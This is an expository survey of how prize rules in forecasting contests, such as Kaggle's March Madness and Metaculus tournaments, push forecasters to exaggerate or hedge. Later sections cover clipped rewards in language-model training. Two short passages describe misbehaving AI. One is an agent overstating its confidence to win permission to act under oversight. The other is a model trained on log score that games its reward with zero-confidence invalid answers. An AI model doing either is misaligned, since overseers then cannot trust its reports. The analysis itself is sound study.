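Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic formula for choosing the winner, whether the highest total or another, can make a contest strictly incentive compatible. A formula is deterministic if the reports and outcomes fully determine who wins. A contest is strictly incentive compatible if the truthful report always gives a forecaster a higher chance of winning than any other report, whatever she believes about the events and her rivals.

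The proof is a counting argument. Take one event and hold the rivals' reports fixed. A forecaster's report then has one of four consequences: she wins whether or not the event happens, only if it happens, only if it doesn't, or never. Among five possible reports, say 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, at least two must therefore have the same consequence. If 0.7 and 0.9 do, a forecaster who believes 0.7 has the same chance of winning if she reports 0.9, so reporting truthfully isn't strictly better.

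With m events there are 2^m combinations of outcomes, and each report wins in some set of those combinations. The number of possible sets is 2^(2^m), which is 16 for two events, 256 for three and a number with 309 digits for ten. This number is finite, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many reports, so some different reports must win in exactly the same combinations.

This result establishes only that some false report does as well as the truth, not that any does better. In some deterministic contests, nobody gains by lying. For example, an organizer could give the prize to Ann if her report is on the correct side of one half and to Bob otherwise. Ann can't improve on her honest report, and Bob's report has no effect. But Ann has no reason to report 0.7 rather than 0.9, so the contest elicits one bit of information from her and none from Bob.

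The counting argument also doesn't limit how close to truthful the reports in a contest can be. With ten events, there are so many sets that two reports sharing the same one could differ by too little to matter. Whether forecasters stay near their beliefs depends on the rule, the number of questions and the strength of the competition. The theorem doesn't apply to contests that choose the winner partly by lottery.

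*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to noise in the outcomes. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, a forecaster who reported 0.06 scores badly and loses to a worse forecaster who reported 0.4. The paper proves that, for a broad range of distributions, a deterministic contest can have an honest equilibrium if it scores forecasters against the true probability rather than the outcome. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem. An equilibrium requires honesty to be best only when the others are honest too, and the true probability can take infinitely many values, so the counting argument no longer applies.

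No organizer can observe the true probability, so the result is more useful for explaining why forecasters misreport than for designing a contest. The explanation also seems incomplete. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, the judges compare forecasts with the exact truth, and forecasters still exaggerate because public information draws their rivals' forecasts together. The properties Srinivasan and colleagues use include one that spreads predictions around the truth in the same way wherever the truth lies. A similar condition protects honesty in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model. Scoring against the true probability removes the chance to benefit from a lucky outcome, but forecasters can still gain by moving away from their rivals' forecasts.

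### Gambling on basketball

The best documented case is a yearly contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to predict the American college basketball tournament known as March Madness. Entrants submit a probability for each of the 2,278 possible pairings of the 68 teams, but only the games that take place count. In *On log-loss and scoring the NCAA tournament*, Lopez warns that because only 63 games count, the submission most likely to finish first is not the one with the best expected log score.

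Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organization Battelle, won in 2017. Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket* says he beat more than 440 competitors. In a Kaggle interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he explained that he built one model of who would win each game and another of what his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, which carried prizes. In effect, he solved the same problem that the forecaster with a belief of 0.8 faces, but with hundreds of rivals and dozens of games.

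Other entrants had reached the same idea by simpler methods. Arfa (2015), whose team finished 79th of 341, advised future competitors to gamble more by adjusting a few predictions by hand, and observed that most of the top and bottom teams had done so. A few adjustments could make a large difference to a team's rank because the scores that year were close. The winner's average log score was −0.439 and the median was −0.489, a gap of 0.05 per game, or about 3.2 points over 63 games.

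Suppose an entrant at the median gave each side 50% in five evenly matched games. If they had instead put 99.9% on one side in each game, five correct picks would have added about 3.5 points, enough to pass the winner. The chance of getting all five right is 1 in 32, whereas an average entrant in a field of 341 has a 1 in 341 chance of winning. A single wrong pick would have lost them 6.2 points and sent them toward the bottom of the table, where the reward is the same as in the middle.

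In *To Gamble or Not to Gamble in Kaggle's March Madness Competition*, an entrant who writes as adamwlev argues that predictions close to the average submission reduce the chance of a top-five place, even if they are the true odds. Kaggle let each competitor submit two entries, and adamwlev welcomed this because competitors could aim for accuracy with one and the prize money with the other. The organizer wouldn't necessarily know which entry was meant to be accurate.

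These are the entrants' own accounts, and a single tournament can't show how much the strategy contributed to Landgraf's win. Luck also plays a large part. After winning the contest in another year, Lopez and Gregory Matthews estimated that even under their most optimistic assumptions, their entry had about a 12% chance of finishing first and slightly less than a 50% chance of reaching the top ten, according to Inside Science.

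The field has since grown, which makes it harder for an ordinary honest entry to come first. In *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, LaRock (2026) describes tuning a model for the Brier score and finishing 21st of 3,485 entries in that year's contest, inside the top 1%. So an entry aimed at accuracy can still do very well, though one result doesn't show whether aiming at the top places would have done better.

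Landgraf did nothing wrong, and his method was the rational response to the prizes. Witkowski and colleagues see two problems for an organizer who wants good forecasts. The winning submission is designed to win, so its probabilities aren't the best available estimates. Competitors also put effort into predicting each other that could have gone into predicting the games.

### Can exaggeration make the crowd wiser?

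An organizer who cares about the average forecast might welcome some exaggeration. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer study a contest in which the closest forecast of a quantity wins. Each forecaster has one signal that they all share and one private signal. In equilibrium, the forecasters exaggerate their private information, and their average forecast is more accurate than it would be if they all forecast truthfully.

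A plain average of honest forecasts puts too much weight on what everyone already knows. Each forecaster sensibly gives this public information a large weight because her own private signal is noisy. Averaging thousands of forecasts cancels the noise in the private signals but leaves the weight on the public information as large as before.

In the growth example, suppose the public estimate is again 2% and growth will in fact be 4%. The private signals vary but average 4%. Honest forecasters give their signals a weight of one half, so their average forecast is 3%. Contestants give theirs a weight of 0.618, so their average forecast is about 3.24%, which is closer to the truth. With a very large crowd, this lowers the expected squared error of the average forecast by about 42%. But the expected squared error of an individual forecast is about 6% higher than under honesty. Competition therefore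 helps an organizer who averages the forecasts of a crowd but hurts one who relies on a single forecaster, even the winner.

Witkowski and colleagues reply that nobody has to use a plain average. Other methods, such as averaging the forecasts and then moving the result away from one half, consistently beat it in practice and can take advantage of truthful reports. In the growth example, a reader who knows that honest forecasters give their private evidence a weight of one half can double the distance between the average forecast and the public estimate. This changes the honest average of 3% to the correct answer, 4%, while the competitive average is 3.24%.

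A reader could undo the competitive forecasts as well, by dividing the distance by 0.618. But the honest weight depends only on how good the two kinds of information are, whereas the competitive weight also depends on the prizes, the number of rivals and what the forecasters expect of each other, and she would have to get all of these right. Lichtendahl and his co-authors also find that when private signals are strongly correlated, forecasters choose their reports partly at random, and no formula can recover an individual belief exactly from such a report. Their theorem concerns forecasts of a quantity, so it doesn't directly show that averaging helps when contestants exaggerate the probabilities of yes-or-no events.

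## Does sharing a prize in proportion to scores solve the problem?

To stop forecasters from gambling on first place, an organizer could divide the prize in proportion to their scores. A forecaster who finishes a hundredth of a point behind the leader then earns almost as much as the leader. This removes the jump in reward at first place, but it doesn't make truthful estimates the best strategy, because the value of a point now depends on how well everyone else did.

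### Dividing by everyone's scores

Witkowski and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and one event. Each forecaster's chance of winning the prize is her quadratic score divided by the sum of both scores, so her expected winnings are the same as if the two shared the prize in that proportion. The first forecaster believes the event has a probability of 0.5, and her rival always reports 1. The first two rows below are from Witkowski and colleagues.

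| Report | Share if it happens | Share if not | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3/7 | 1 | 0.714 |
| 0.8 | 24/49 | 1 | 0.745 |
| 0.99 | just under 1/2 | 1 | 0.750 |

If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and the first forecaster takes the whole prize, even if her own score is tiny. She therefore only needs to consider her share if the event happens, and that share grows as her report approaches 1. If she reported exactly 1, however, both would score zero if the event didn't happen, and their shares would be undefined.

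The tilted belief gives the same answer. If her score is S and her rivals' scores sum to F, her share is S/(S + F). The value of an extra point is the slope of this share, F/(S + F)². If the event fails, F and the slope are both zero, so that outcome gets no weight and the tilted belief is 1 for any true belief above zero.

Witkowski and colleagues say that this kind of division biases forecasts toward less likely outcomes. This is true in the more ordinary case where forecasters broadly agree. If n forecasters all earn the same score S, then F is (n − 1)S and the slope is (n − 1)/(n²S). A point is therefore worth more when everyone's score is low, which happens when the unlikely outcome occurs. The example Witkowski and colleagues give can't show this bias, because the forecaster in it considers both outcomes equally likely and moves toward the one her rival is sure of.

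Suppose a large field all report 0.7. Each of them earns 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't, so a point buys a larger share in the second case. A forecaster who also believes 0.7 does best to report

0.7 × 0.51 / (0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 0.91) ≈ 0.57.

If all the forecasters share this belief and reason the same way, their reports settle at about 0.62, no matter how many forecasters there are. The skill score failed because its divisor, too, depended on the outcome.

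The two-person example gives the opposite result because the rival scores so low when the event fails. A larger F makes a point worth less when F is above S, as it usually is with several rivals, and worth more when F is below S.

### The exponential rule

Proportional sharing requires scores that are never negative. The quadratic score qualifies, but scores based on the logarithm can be negative, so an organizer has to convert them first. Metaculus has tried two conversions in its tournaments.

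The first dates from 2021. As Metaculus (2022) sets it out, a forecaster's score on a question is ln(f/m), averaged over the time the question is open, where f is the probability she gave to what happened and m is the median forecast of the community. Her "take" is

coverage × e^(sum of her question scores),

where coverage measures how much of the time she had a forecast standing. Her prize is her take divided by the sum of everyone's takes. In Metaculus's example with a $1,000 pool, a forecaster with a score of 1.85 and coverage of 75% has a take of 4.78 and wins $779. A bot that copies the median whenever it is visible has a score of zero, but still wins $68. (Metaculus switched from base-2 to natural logarithms in April 2022, which changed the displayed scores but not the prizes.)

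On a single question that everyone forecasts throughout, each forecaster's take is f/m, where f is the probability they gave to what happened and m is the median. The median cancels when the prize is divided, so forecasters share it in proportion to f. A commenter in *Is there a good way to award a fixed prize*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested this arrangement as a possible way to get honest estimates.

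Without the division, certainty would again be the best report. With it, the best report depends on what the others say and how many of them there are. Here is the best report for someone who believes 0.7 when all her rivals report 0.8:

| Forecasters, including her | Best report |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0 |

In a large field, a report of r earns her an expected prize proportional to 0.7r/0.8 + 0.3(1 − r)/0.2, which is 0.875r + 1.5(1 − r). She should therefore report 0 for an event that she thinks is 70% likely. If the event happens, she shares the prize with a crowd that gave it 80%, whereas if it doesn't, the crowd put only 20% on that outcome and her share is larger. In a small field, her own report is a large part of the divisor, so each extra bit of probability she puts on an outcome adds less to her share than the last, and she has less reason to make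 an extreme report.

With many questions, a forecaster's incentives depend on her share of the pool. If the rivals' takes are fixed and her share is h, an extra unit of score is worth h(1 − h). This value rises until she has half the pool, then falls. A forecaster with a small share therefore gains by moving her forecasts away from her rivals', while one who expects most of the money gains by staying close to them.

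Metaculus said it based the rule on "incentive-compatible" Kelly betting, in which a gambler maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. The logarithm of a forecaster's share of the prize is her total score, plus a term for coverage, minus the logarithm of the sum of all takes. In a large field, one person's report hardly affects that sum. The rule therefore rewards near-honesty in someone who wants to maximize the expected logarithm of her prize, but when prizes are small, most people would rather maximize the expected prize itself.

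*The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule* reaches a compatible conclusion about a related contest, in which forecasters bet against each other as Kelly bettors. Its scoring rule isn't proper, but reporting nearly honest probabilities is an equilibrium under realistic conditions. However, these forecasters are trying to maximize their long-run wealth, whereas a tournament pays out once.

### Why Metaculus switched to squares

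In March 2024 Metaculus replaced the exponential with the square of each forecaster's total Peer score. A skipped question counts as zero, and a negative total earns nothing.

Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* illustrates the rule with five forecasters, 30 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. The first forecaster averages +40 a question and ends with 1,200 points. The second is just as good but joins halfway through and ends with 600. The third ends with 300, and the other two with −600 and −1,500. The five forecasters win $762, $190, $48, $0 and $0, respectively.

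One reason for the change was that the exponential had sometimes given one person more than 90% of a prize pool, which discouraged anyone who fell behind early. With an exponential, the ratio between two people's prizes depends on the difference between their total scores, and differences grow with the number of questions. A forecaster who averages 0.1 more log score per question than her rival wins about 20 times as much after 30 questions and about 22,000 times as much after 100. With squaring, the ratio between prizes depends on the ratio between the totals, which needn't grow with the number of questions.

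Sylvain compares the options on data from past tournaments in *New Tournament Scoring*. The old rule gave the best forecaster 41% of the money on average and the top ten 61%. Squared Peer scores would have given them 21% and 73%. Sharing in proportion to the plain totals would have given everyone a very small part. Metaculus also considered an exponential of the average score, scaled up as if every tournament had the same number of questions. But the versions that concentrated the prizes enough left a good forecaster who joined halfway through with only 3% of what she would otherwise have won.

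Metaculus also chose to square scores to encourage people to forecast early and on every question. Someone who earns points at a steady rate but answers only half the questions gets half the total score, and so about a quarter of the prize they would have won by answering them all, compared with about 39% under the old rule. But squaring also makes some false reports profitable.

Sylvain advises forecasters to always predict their honest belief to maximize their total score. This is right about the total, but each forecaster's prize depends on their score relative to everyone else's.

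The rule seems not to have changed in 2026. The Metaculus FAQ still described the squared sum in late August, and Metaculus's announcement of that summer's $50,000 forecasting bot tournament mentions no new way of dividing the money. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported in September that people in the Metaculus Cup shared $5,000 in proportion to their points, but this is probably loose wording. The general competition rules, which Metaculus (2025) last revised in June of that year, refer to the same scoring system unless a tournament's own page says otherwise.

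### What each step does to the forecasts

The squared rule has four nonlinear steps: the floor at zero, the square, the division and a minimum payment. Each affects a different group of forecasters.

The floor, which sets negative totals to zero, matters most to people near or below zero. Someone at −600 with a few questions left earns nothing whether she forecasts honestly or does worse, so she may as well gamble. Manifold, a prediction-market site, ran into the same problem when it designed a trading tournament. According to its *Trading tournament payouts*, traders can lose money on markets but can't receive a negative payout, which encourages riskier and more concentrated bets. The exponential rule had no such floor, and in the 2022 example a forecaster with a negative score still won $108. Sylvain concedes that the floor is arbitrary.

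The square makes a point worth more to a forecaster when her total is higher. Because Peer scores measure her against the field, this gives her a reason to move her report away from the field's forecast, which isn't always exaggeration. The table shows her best report on one last question if she believes 0.7. The figures apply when all her rivals give the same report and her share of the pool is small enough for the divisor to stay roughly constant.

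| Points already earned | Rivals' report | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 600 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 600 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.999 |

If her rivals also report 0.7, an honest report earns a Peer score of zero whether or not the event happens, so her total stays the same and she has no reason to misreport. If they report 0.9, honesty earns her −25 points when the event happens and +110 when it doesn't. A point is then worth more to her when the event doesn't happen, so she lowers her report to 0.65. If she has only 100 points, a wrong answer can lose her at most those 100, because her total can't fall below zero. She therefore reports 99.9%, the highest probability that Metaculus allows.

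The division works against the square for anyone near the top. If her total is T and the squares of her rivals' totals add up to F, her share is T²/(T² + F). The slope of this curve rises until she has a quarter of the pool and falls from there on. A forecaster below a quarter gains by moving away from the field, and one above it gains by moving closer to protect her lead. (This treats her rivals' totals as fixed. In a small field it is only approximate, because the Peer scores on a question add up to zero and her gains come out of their totals.)

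Few people are above that line. In one bot tournament run by Metaculus, the winner scored 4,020 points and received $9,658, while the runner-up among those paid scored 2,737 points and received $4,477. The winner had 47% more points but received more than twice the money. The prizes add up to about $30,000, so the winner received 32% of the pool and the runner-up 15%. Everyone except the winner was on the part of the curve that rewards moving away from the field.

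The minimum payment makes a forecaster's prize jump from zero to the minimum once her score is high enough. For tournaments that end after June 1, 2025, Metaculus pays no prize below $50 (previously $10) and gives the remaining money to forecasters with higher scores. The third forecaster in Sylvain's example would now get nothing instead of $48, because she has 300 points and would need about 308 to reach $50.

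Suppose one question remains, and she and everyone else believe the probability is 0.5. If she reports 0.5, she stays at 300 and gets nothing. If she reports 0.6, she gains 18 points or loses 22, so she has an even chance of winning about $53. The false report lowers her expected score by only about 2 points. The minimum doesn't create this incentive for someone whose score is far from it.

In a large contest, the threshold can be close to the top. Scott Alexander reports in *Open Thread 419* that the leading finishers among 2,975 entrants in the 2025 forecasting contest run by his blog and Metaculus received about $100 each. Under the squared rule, a forecaster with 71% as many points as someone who earns $100 is entitled to about $50, so anyone with fewer points would get nothing under the current minimum.

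## What do pass marks, caps and floors on the total reward?

The $50 minimum in Metaculus tournaments works partly like a pass mark. Under a full pass mark, everyone whose total reaches the mark gets the same reward, however far above it they score, so a forecaster should choose the reports that give her the best chance of reaching it.

Suppose a forecaster reports probabilities for two independent events and believes each has a probability of 0.7. She passes if her squared errors add up to at most c, which is equivalent to a pass mark of 2 − c on her total quadratic score.

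| Largest error allowed (c) | Best report | Chance of passing | Chance if truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | (1, 1) | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.00 | 0.49 |

### Covering the likely outcomes

These numbers can be explained by treating the two reports as the coordinates of a point in a unit square. The corners are the four possible outcomes, with probability 0.49 for (1, 1), 0.21 each for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.09 for (0, 0). By Pythagoras, the summed squared error is the squared distance from the point to the corner for the actual outcome. The forecaster therefore passes if that corner lies within a circle of radius √c around her point. To maximize her chance of passing, she should choose the point whose circle contains the corners with the highest total probability.

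When c is 0.10, the radius is about 0.32. The corners are at least 1 apart, so the circle can cover only one, and she picks the most likely one. The corner nearest the truthful point is 0.42 away, so an honest forecaster fails whatever happens. When c is 0.25, the radius is 0.50. A circle centered on the midpoint of the right-hand edge just reaches both ends of that edge, so she passes whenever the first event happens. When c is 0.50, a circle around the center of the square reaches all four corners, so she passes whatever happens.

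The forecaster therefore does best to exaggerate under a strict pass mark and to hedge under a lenient one. Under the middle one, she does best to exaggerate about one event and hedge about the other, reporting (1, 0.5) even though she considers them equally likely. Reporting (0.5, 1) passes just as often.

Some pass marks leave honesty tied for best. If c is at least 0.18 but below 0.25, no circle can cover more than one corner, and the circle around her honest report, (0.7, 0.7), covers the most likely one. This depends on her belief. If she gave each event a probability of 0.6, an honest report could pass only if c were at least 0.32, and at that level (1, 0.5) passes more often.

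The same thing happens with more events. With ten independent events, each with a probability of 0.7, and c equal to 1, a truthful forecaster passes only if all ten happen, which has a probability of 2.8%. If she reports 0.9 for each, she also passes when exactly one event doesn't happen, which raises her chance of passing to 14.9%. If c is 2.5, she is certain to pass if she reports 0.5 for every event, but has only an 85% chance if she reports truthfully.

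The log score changes the shape of the region but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. A pass mark on the summed log scores sets a minimum for the product of the probabilities she gave to what happened. Over the four possible outcomes of two events, these products add up to 1, so at most two of them can reach 0.5. If the minimum is 0.5, a report of (1, 0.5) again passes with probability 0.70. The truthful report never passes, because it gives only 0.49 to the most likely outcome.

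Pass marks do less harm when people forecast a quantity than when they forecast yes-or-no events. If a forecaster's belief about next year's growth is bell-shaped, reporting her best estimate gives her the best chance of landing within a given distance of the truth. Liu and Saona mention a 2026 result by Wu on forecasters who can pay for more precise information. The rule that gets the most precision out of them pays the whole budget if the report is close enough to the truth, and nothing otherwise. With yes-or-no events, each outcome is 0 or 1, while an honest probability is usually somewhere in between.

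### A pass mark on the report itself

An organizer can also keep rewarding the report with a proper score while using it to make a decision. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an agent who earns a proper score for her stated probability of success and also gains if the report wins her permission to act. One of its applications is the oversight of AI agents, where a model's stated confidence determines whether it may act.

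Suppose the score is quadratic, permission is worth 0.04 points to the agent, and the organizer wants to approve anyone who believes the action has at least a 60% chance of success. If he requires a report of at least 0.6, an agent who believes 0.45 will report 0.6, because this lowers her expected score by only 0.0225 points. He therefore approves every agent whose belief is above 0.4.

If the organizer raises the bar to 0.8, an agent who believes 0.6 would have to give up exactly 0.04 points to reach it. Anyone more confident gains by reporting at least 0.8, and anyone less confident doesn't, so the organizer approves exactly the agents he wanted to approve. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that such a bar works for every strictly proper score and any distribution of beliefs, as long as permission isn't so valuable that the marginal agent would report certainty to get it. In this example, the limit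 on permission's value is 0.16 points.

The organizer has to know how much the agent values permission relative to her score. He can make the right decision, but he doesn't learn the probabilities behind it, because everyone whose probability is between 0.6 and 0.8 reports 0.8.

### Caps and floors

A cap limits the highest reward and a floor limits the lowest. Each point of score changes the reward by one point between these limits and not at all beyond them, so the forecaster can ignore any outcome that takes her total past a limit.

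This gives the tilted belief a simple meaning. The weight w₁ is now the probability that the total stays within the limits if the event happens, and w₀ is the same probability if it doesn't. Putting these into the formula gives

r = P(the event happens | the total stays within the limits).

The forecaster reports what she would believe if someone told her that her total would end up within the limits. This holds when the component rules are smooth and no possible total falls exactly on a limit.

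Suppose a forecaster believes that two independent events each have a probability of 0.9, and the sum of the two log scores is floored at −4. The total would fall below −4 only if neither event happened. Small changes to the reports don't affect the score in that case, so the forecaster can ignore it. Given that at least one event happens, each has a probability of 0.9/0.99, so the best report for each is about 0.91.

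If the organizer raises the floor to −3, the best report jumps to certainty. Here are the rewards for certainty and for the truth:

| What happens | Probability | Reward for (1, 1) | Reward for (0.9, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both events | 0.81 | 0 | −0.21 |
| One of them | 0.18 | −3 | −2.41 |
| Neither | 0.01 | −3 | −3 |
| Expected reward | | **−0.57** | −0.63 |

A single miss after a report of certainty would bring an infinite loss without the floor. The floor limits the loss to three points, and a second miss adds nothing to it. A report of 0.91 still satisfies the formula, but it is only the best among nearby reports and earns about −0.63, as the truthful report does.

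A floor makes the reward a convex function of the total score and a cap makes it concave, so a cap usually leads to hedging. In the earlier example, the forecaster gives each of two events a probability of 0.7 and is paid by the quadratic score. Reporting truthfully earns her 1.82 if both events happen and at most 1.42 otherwise. If the organizer caps the total at 1.6, she does best to report about 0.55 for both, which just reaches the cap if both happen. A higher report would earn nothing more if both happen and would earn less otherwise. Her expected reward is 1.54, compared with 1.47 for reporting truthfully. If the cap is 1.5, she can report 0.5 for both and earn the full 1.5 whatever happens.

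### Three places to put a limit

People often limit log scores because one confident mistake can otherwise outweigh everything else. They can restrict the reports that forecasters may submit, clip each component score, or clip the sum, and these methods create different incentives. The table again uses two independent events, each of which the forecaster believes has a 0.9 probability. The limits are comparable because a log score of −3 corresponds to a probability of about 5%.

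| Limit | Best report for each event | Expected reward | Expected reward for the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports must lie between 5% and 95% | 0.9 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| Each score floored at −3 | 1 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| Sum floored at −3 | 1 | −0.57 | −0.63 |

Limiting which probabilities forecasters may report doesn't change the scoring rule. Under a proper rule for a single yes-or-no event, the expected score falls as the report moves away from the forecaster's belief. Forecasters whose beliefs are within the allowed range therefore report them, and the others report the nearest limit. The organizer only loses the ability to distinguish beliefs at or beyond a limit, such as 97% and 99% when the upper limit is 97%.

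Clipping each score lets a forecaster's probabilities effectively add up to more than 100%. If she reports 100% and the event happens, her log score is 0, as it should be. If the event doesn't happen, she gets the score she would have received for giving that outcome 5%, so her two probabilities effectively add up to 105%. The floor never affects the honest report of 90%, whose worst score is −2.30, but that report still has a lower expected score than a report of 100%.

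If each question's score has its own floor, the best report on one question doesn't depend on the others. With a floor of −3 on each score, a forecaster does best to report certainty when her belief is above about 87% or below about 13%, and to report honestly in between. When the organizer clips the sum instead, her best report also depends on her scores on the other questions. Suppose she has already lost 2 points on a closed question and the floor for the sum is −3. She can lose only one more point, so on the next question she should report certainty in whichever outcome she thinks is more likely, even if she thinks the two are almost equally likely.

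### Clipped rewards in language-model training

Ye and colleagues recently used a floor when they trained some of their language models to forecast using log scores. To keep the reward finite, they treated any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001, so a forecast could never score below −6.91. Metaculus has the same worst log score, but it restricts the yes-or-no forecasts themselves to between 0.1% and 99.9% instead of clipping the component score.

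In their counterexample to properness, an outcome has a true probability below 0.001, so reporting zero for it scores the same as the truth if it happens and slightly higher if it doesn't. For a yes-or-no event, reporting zero has a higher expected score than the truth for any probability below about 0.0027 (0.001 times e). Just below that threshold, an honest report would score above the floor if the event happened, but this advantage is outweighed by the small gain from reporting zero in the much likelier case that it doesn't.

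The incentive is weak, because a forecaster can gain at most about 0.001 points of expected score per question. The training results show no clear sign of serious harm. Among the runs that used mean-centering alone, the model trained on the floored log score finished with an average log score of −1.54, compared with −1.52 for the one trained on the Brier score. These two runs used different scoring rules, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the floor.

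The main experiments avoided the problem by using the Brier score, which is bounded and so needs no floor. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) gives another reason to prefer a bounded rule when a model also chooses the answer it rates. On a toy prediction task, a model trained with the log score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which made its calibration nearly perfect but its accuracy zero. A model trained with the Brier score kept making real predictions and was right 34.4% of the time.

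Suppose the reward is one point for a correct answer plus the score for the stated confidence. Under the log score, an answer with a 10% chance of being right, reported honestly, earns 0.1 − 0.325 = −0.225 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A floor of 0.001 on the stated confidence doesn't fix this, because it doesn't change the score of a 10% report. With a Brier penalty, an honest answer that is right with probability p earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more.

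Developers also use thresholds when they reward written answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds up weighted scores for several criteria, but sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5 or if two or more are only partly satisfied. This is meant to keep high scores on minor criteria from making up for an essential failure. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with an all-or-nothing reward called Binary RAR, which penalizes a response for any factual inconsistency.

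These rewards don't score stated probabilities, so they can't show whether a pass mark distorts those probabilities. They do create a related incentive to make fewer claims, which may be what the developer wants. If a response makes ten independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%. With five claims, it is 59%.

Another kind of clipping is far more common in this field and limits something else. GRPO and its predecessor PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) clip a ratio of probabilities. As *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, this is the probability that the updated model gives to a token, or fragment of text, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it produced the answer. Write ρ for this ratio and A for the answer's advantage, which measures how much better its reward was than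 the group's average. In the notation of *ReMaRL* (2026), apart from the letter ρ, training maximizes the average of

min{ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A}.

If ε is 0.2 and A is 0.5, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 increases this quantity from 0.5 to 0.6, and raising it further adds nothing. The limit stops a single round of updates from changing the model too much. The reward affects the update through A, which this step doesn't clip, so a very bad forecast still counts as very bad. Ye and colleagues' log-score runs use both the floor on the reward and limits of 0.80 and 1.28 on the ratio. Bereket and Leskovec found that ratio clipping didn't bias the forecasts in their experiments.

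### Cut-offs that keep answers honest

A designer who knows enough about what people might believe can design a cut-off that doesn't reward dishonesty. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) does this for an instructor who wants students to study several topics but can see only their answers.

In their main model, each topic has one yes-or-no question, and both answers start out equally likely. A student who studies a topic learns the answer with a known probability and otherwise learns nothing. So she either knows the answer or considers it a coin flip. She can answer yes, no or "don't know". The instructor can give a score between zero and a fixed maximum.

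One of their designs adds up the scores for the separate questions, subtracts an offset d, and cuts the result off at zero and at the maximum B:

score = min{B, max{0, S₁ + … + Sₙ − d}}.

Hartline and colleagues call this a truncated separate scoring rule and note that it isn't proper in general, even if each component is. Whether it is proper can depend on the offset. Suppose there are three questions, each worth 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer, and the maximum total is 4. With an offset of 3, a student who knows nothing gets zero if she answers "don't know" to all three. If she guesses all three, she gets 0.75 on average, because the floor keeps her total from falling below zero.

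With an offset of 1, guessing no longer helps:

| Answers she knows | Score if honest | Average score if she guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 |

The offset of 1 gives an honest student who knows nothing exactly half the maximum. If she guesses, her total is as likely to rise as to fall by the same amount. The cap and the floor are equally far from her starting total, so they reduce her possible gains and losses equally. A student who knows some answers starts closer to the cap, so the cap reduces her gains from guessing more than the floor reduces her losses, and she has even less reason to guess.

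The proof by Hartline and colleagues uses this symmetry. Their mechanism has a maximum of 11, and its offset gives an ignorant but honest student 5.5. The mechanism also has to make studying worthwhile. Effort on one more topic may be wasted if the student has already reached the cap, so they limit the chance of having reached it to one in nine and multiply the reward for each question by 9/8 to compensate.

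Their other design is a threshold rule. The student gets the full mark of 1 if she gives at least η correct answers and no wrong ones. A single wrong answer reduces her score to zero. If she gives k < η correct answers and says "don't know" to the rest, she gets 1/2^(η − k).

This partial credit keeps her honest. Suppose η is 3 and she knows one answer. Under a plain pass mark, she would guess two more and pass a quarter of the time. The threshold rule gives her a quarter of a point, the average value of her best gamble, for admitting that she knows only one answer, so she has nothing to gain by guessing.

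### What the student may believe

These rules are proper for a student whose beliefs are all 0, ½ or 1. Suppose instead that she knows one answer and thinks "yes" has an independent 70% chance of being right on each of two others. Under the threshold rule with η = 3, she earns 0.25 by saying "don't know" to both and 0.49 on average by saying "yes" to both. She therefore does better by claiming to know answers she only leans toward, and the instructor doesn't learn that she was only 70% sure of them.

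Hartline and colleagues show how to extend a rule like this to every possible belief. The student states her probabilities, and the grader chooses whichever of the original answers gives her the highest expected score under those probabilities. She has no reason to lie, but she may also have no reason to be precise, because beliefs of 0.7 and 0.9 can lead to the same choice. The extended rule is proper but not strictly proper, so it can't be used to get exact probabilities from people. Finding the best answer for each belief can also be computationally hard.

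### Why a designer would want a cut-off

With an unlimited budget, a designer could make any amount of effort worthwhile by multiplying a proper score by a large enough number, but real payments have limits. Liu and Saona explain that a cap on each payment protects the payer in every outcome, while a limit on the average alone would still allow enormous payments in unlikely cases. A floor of zero means the forecaster never has to pay.

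Within such limits, simply adding up scores can be a poor way to reward effort. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* after standard rules failed to motivate students grading each other's work. They compare an average of separate scores with a rule that scores a student only on the question she is most sure about.

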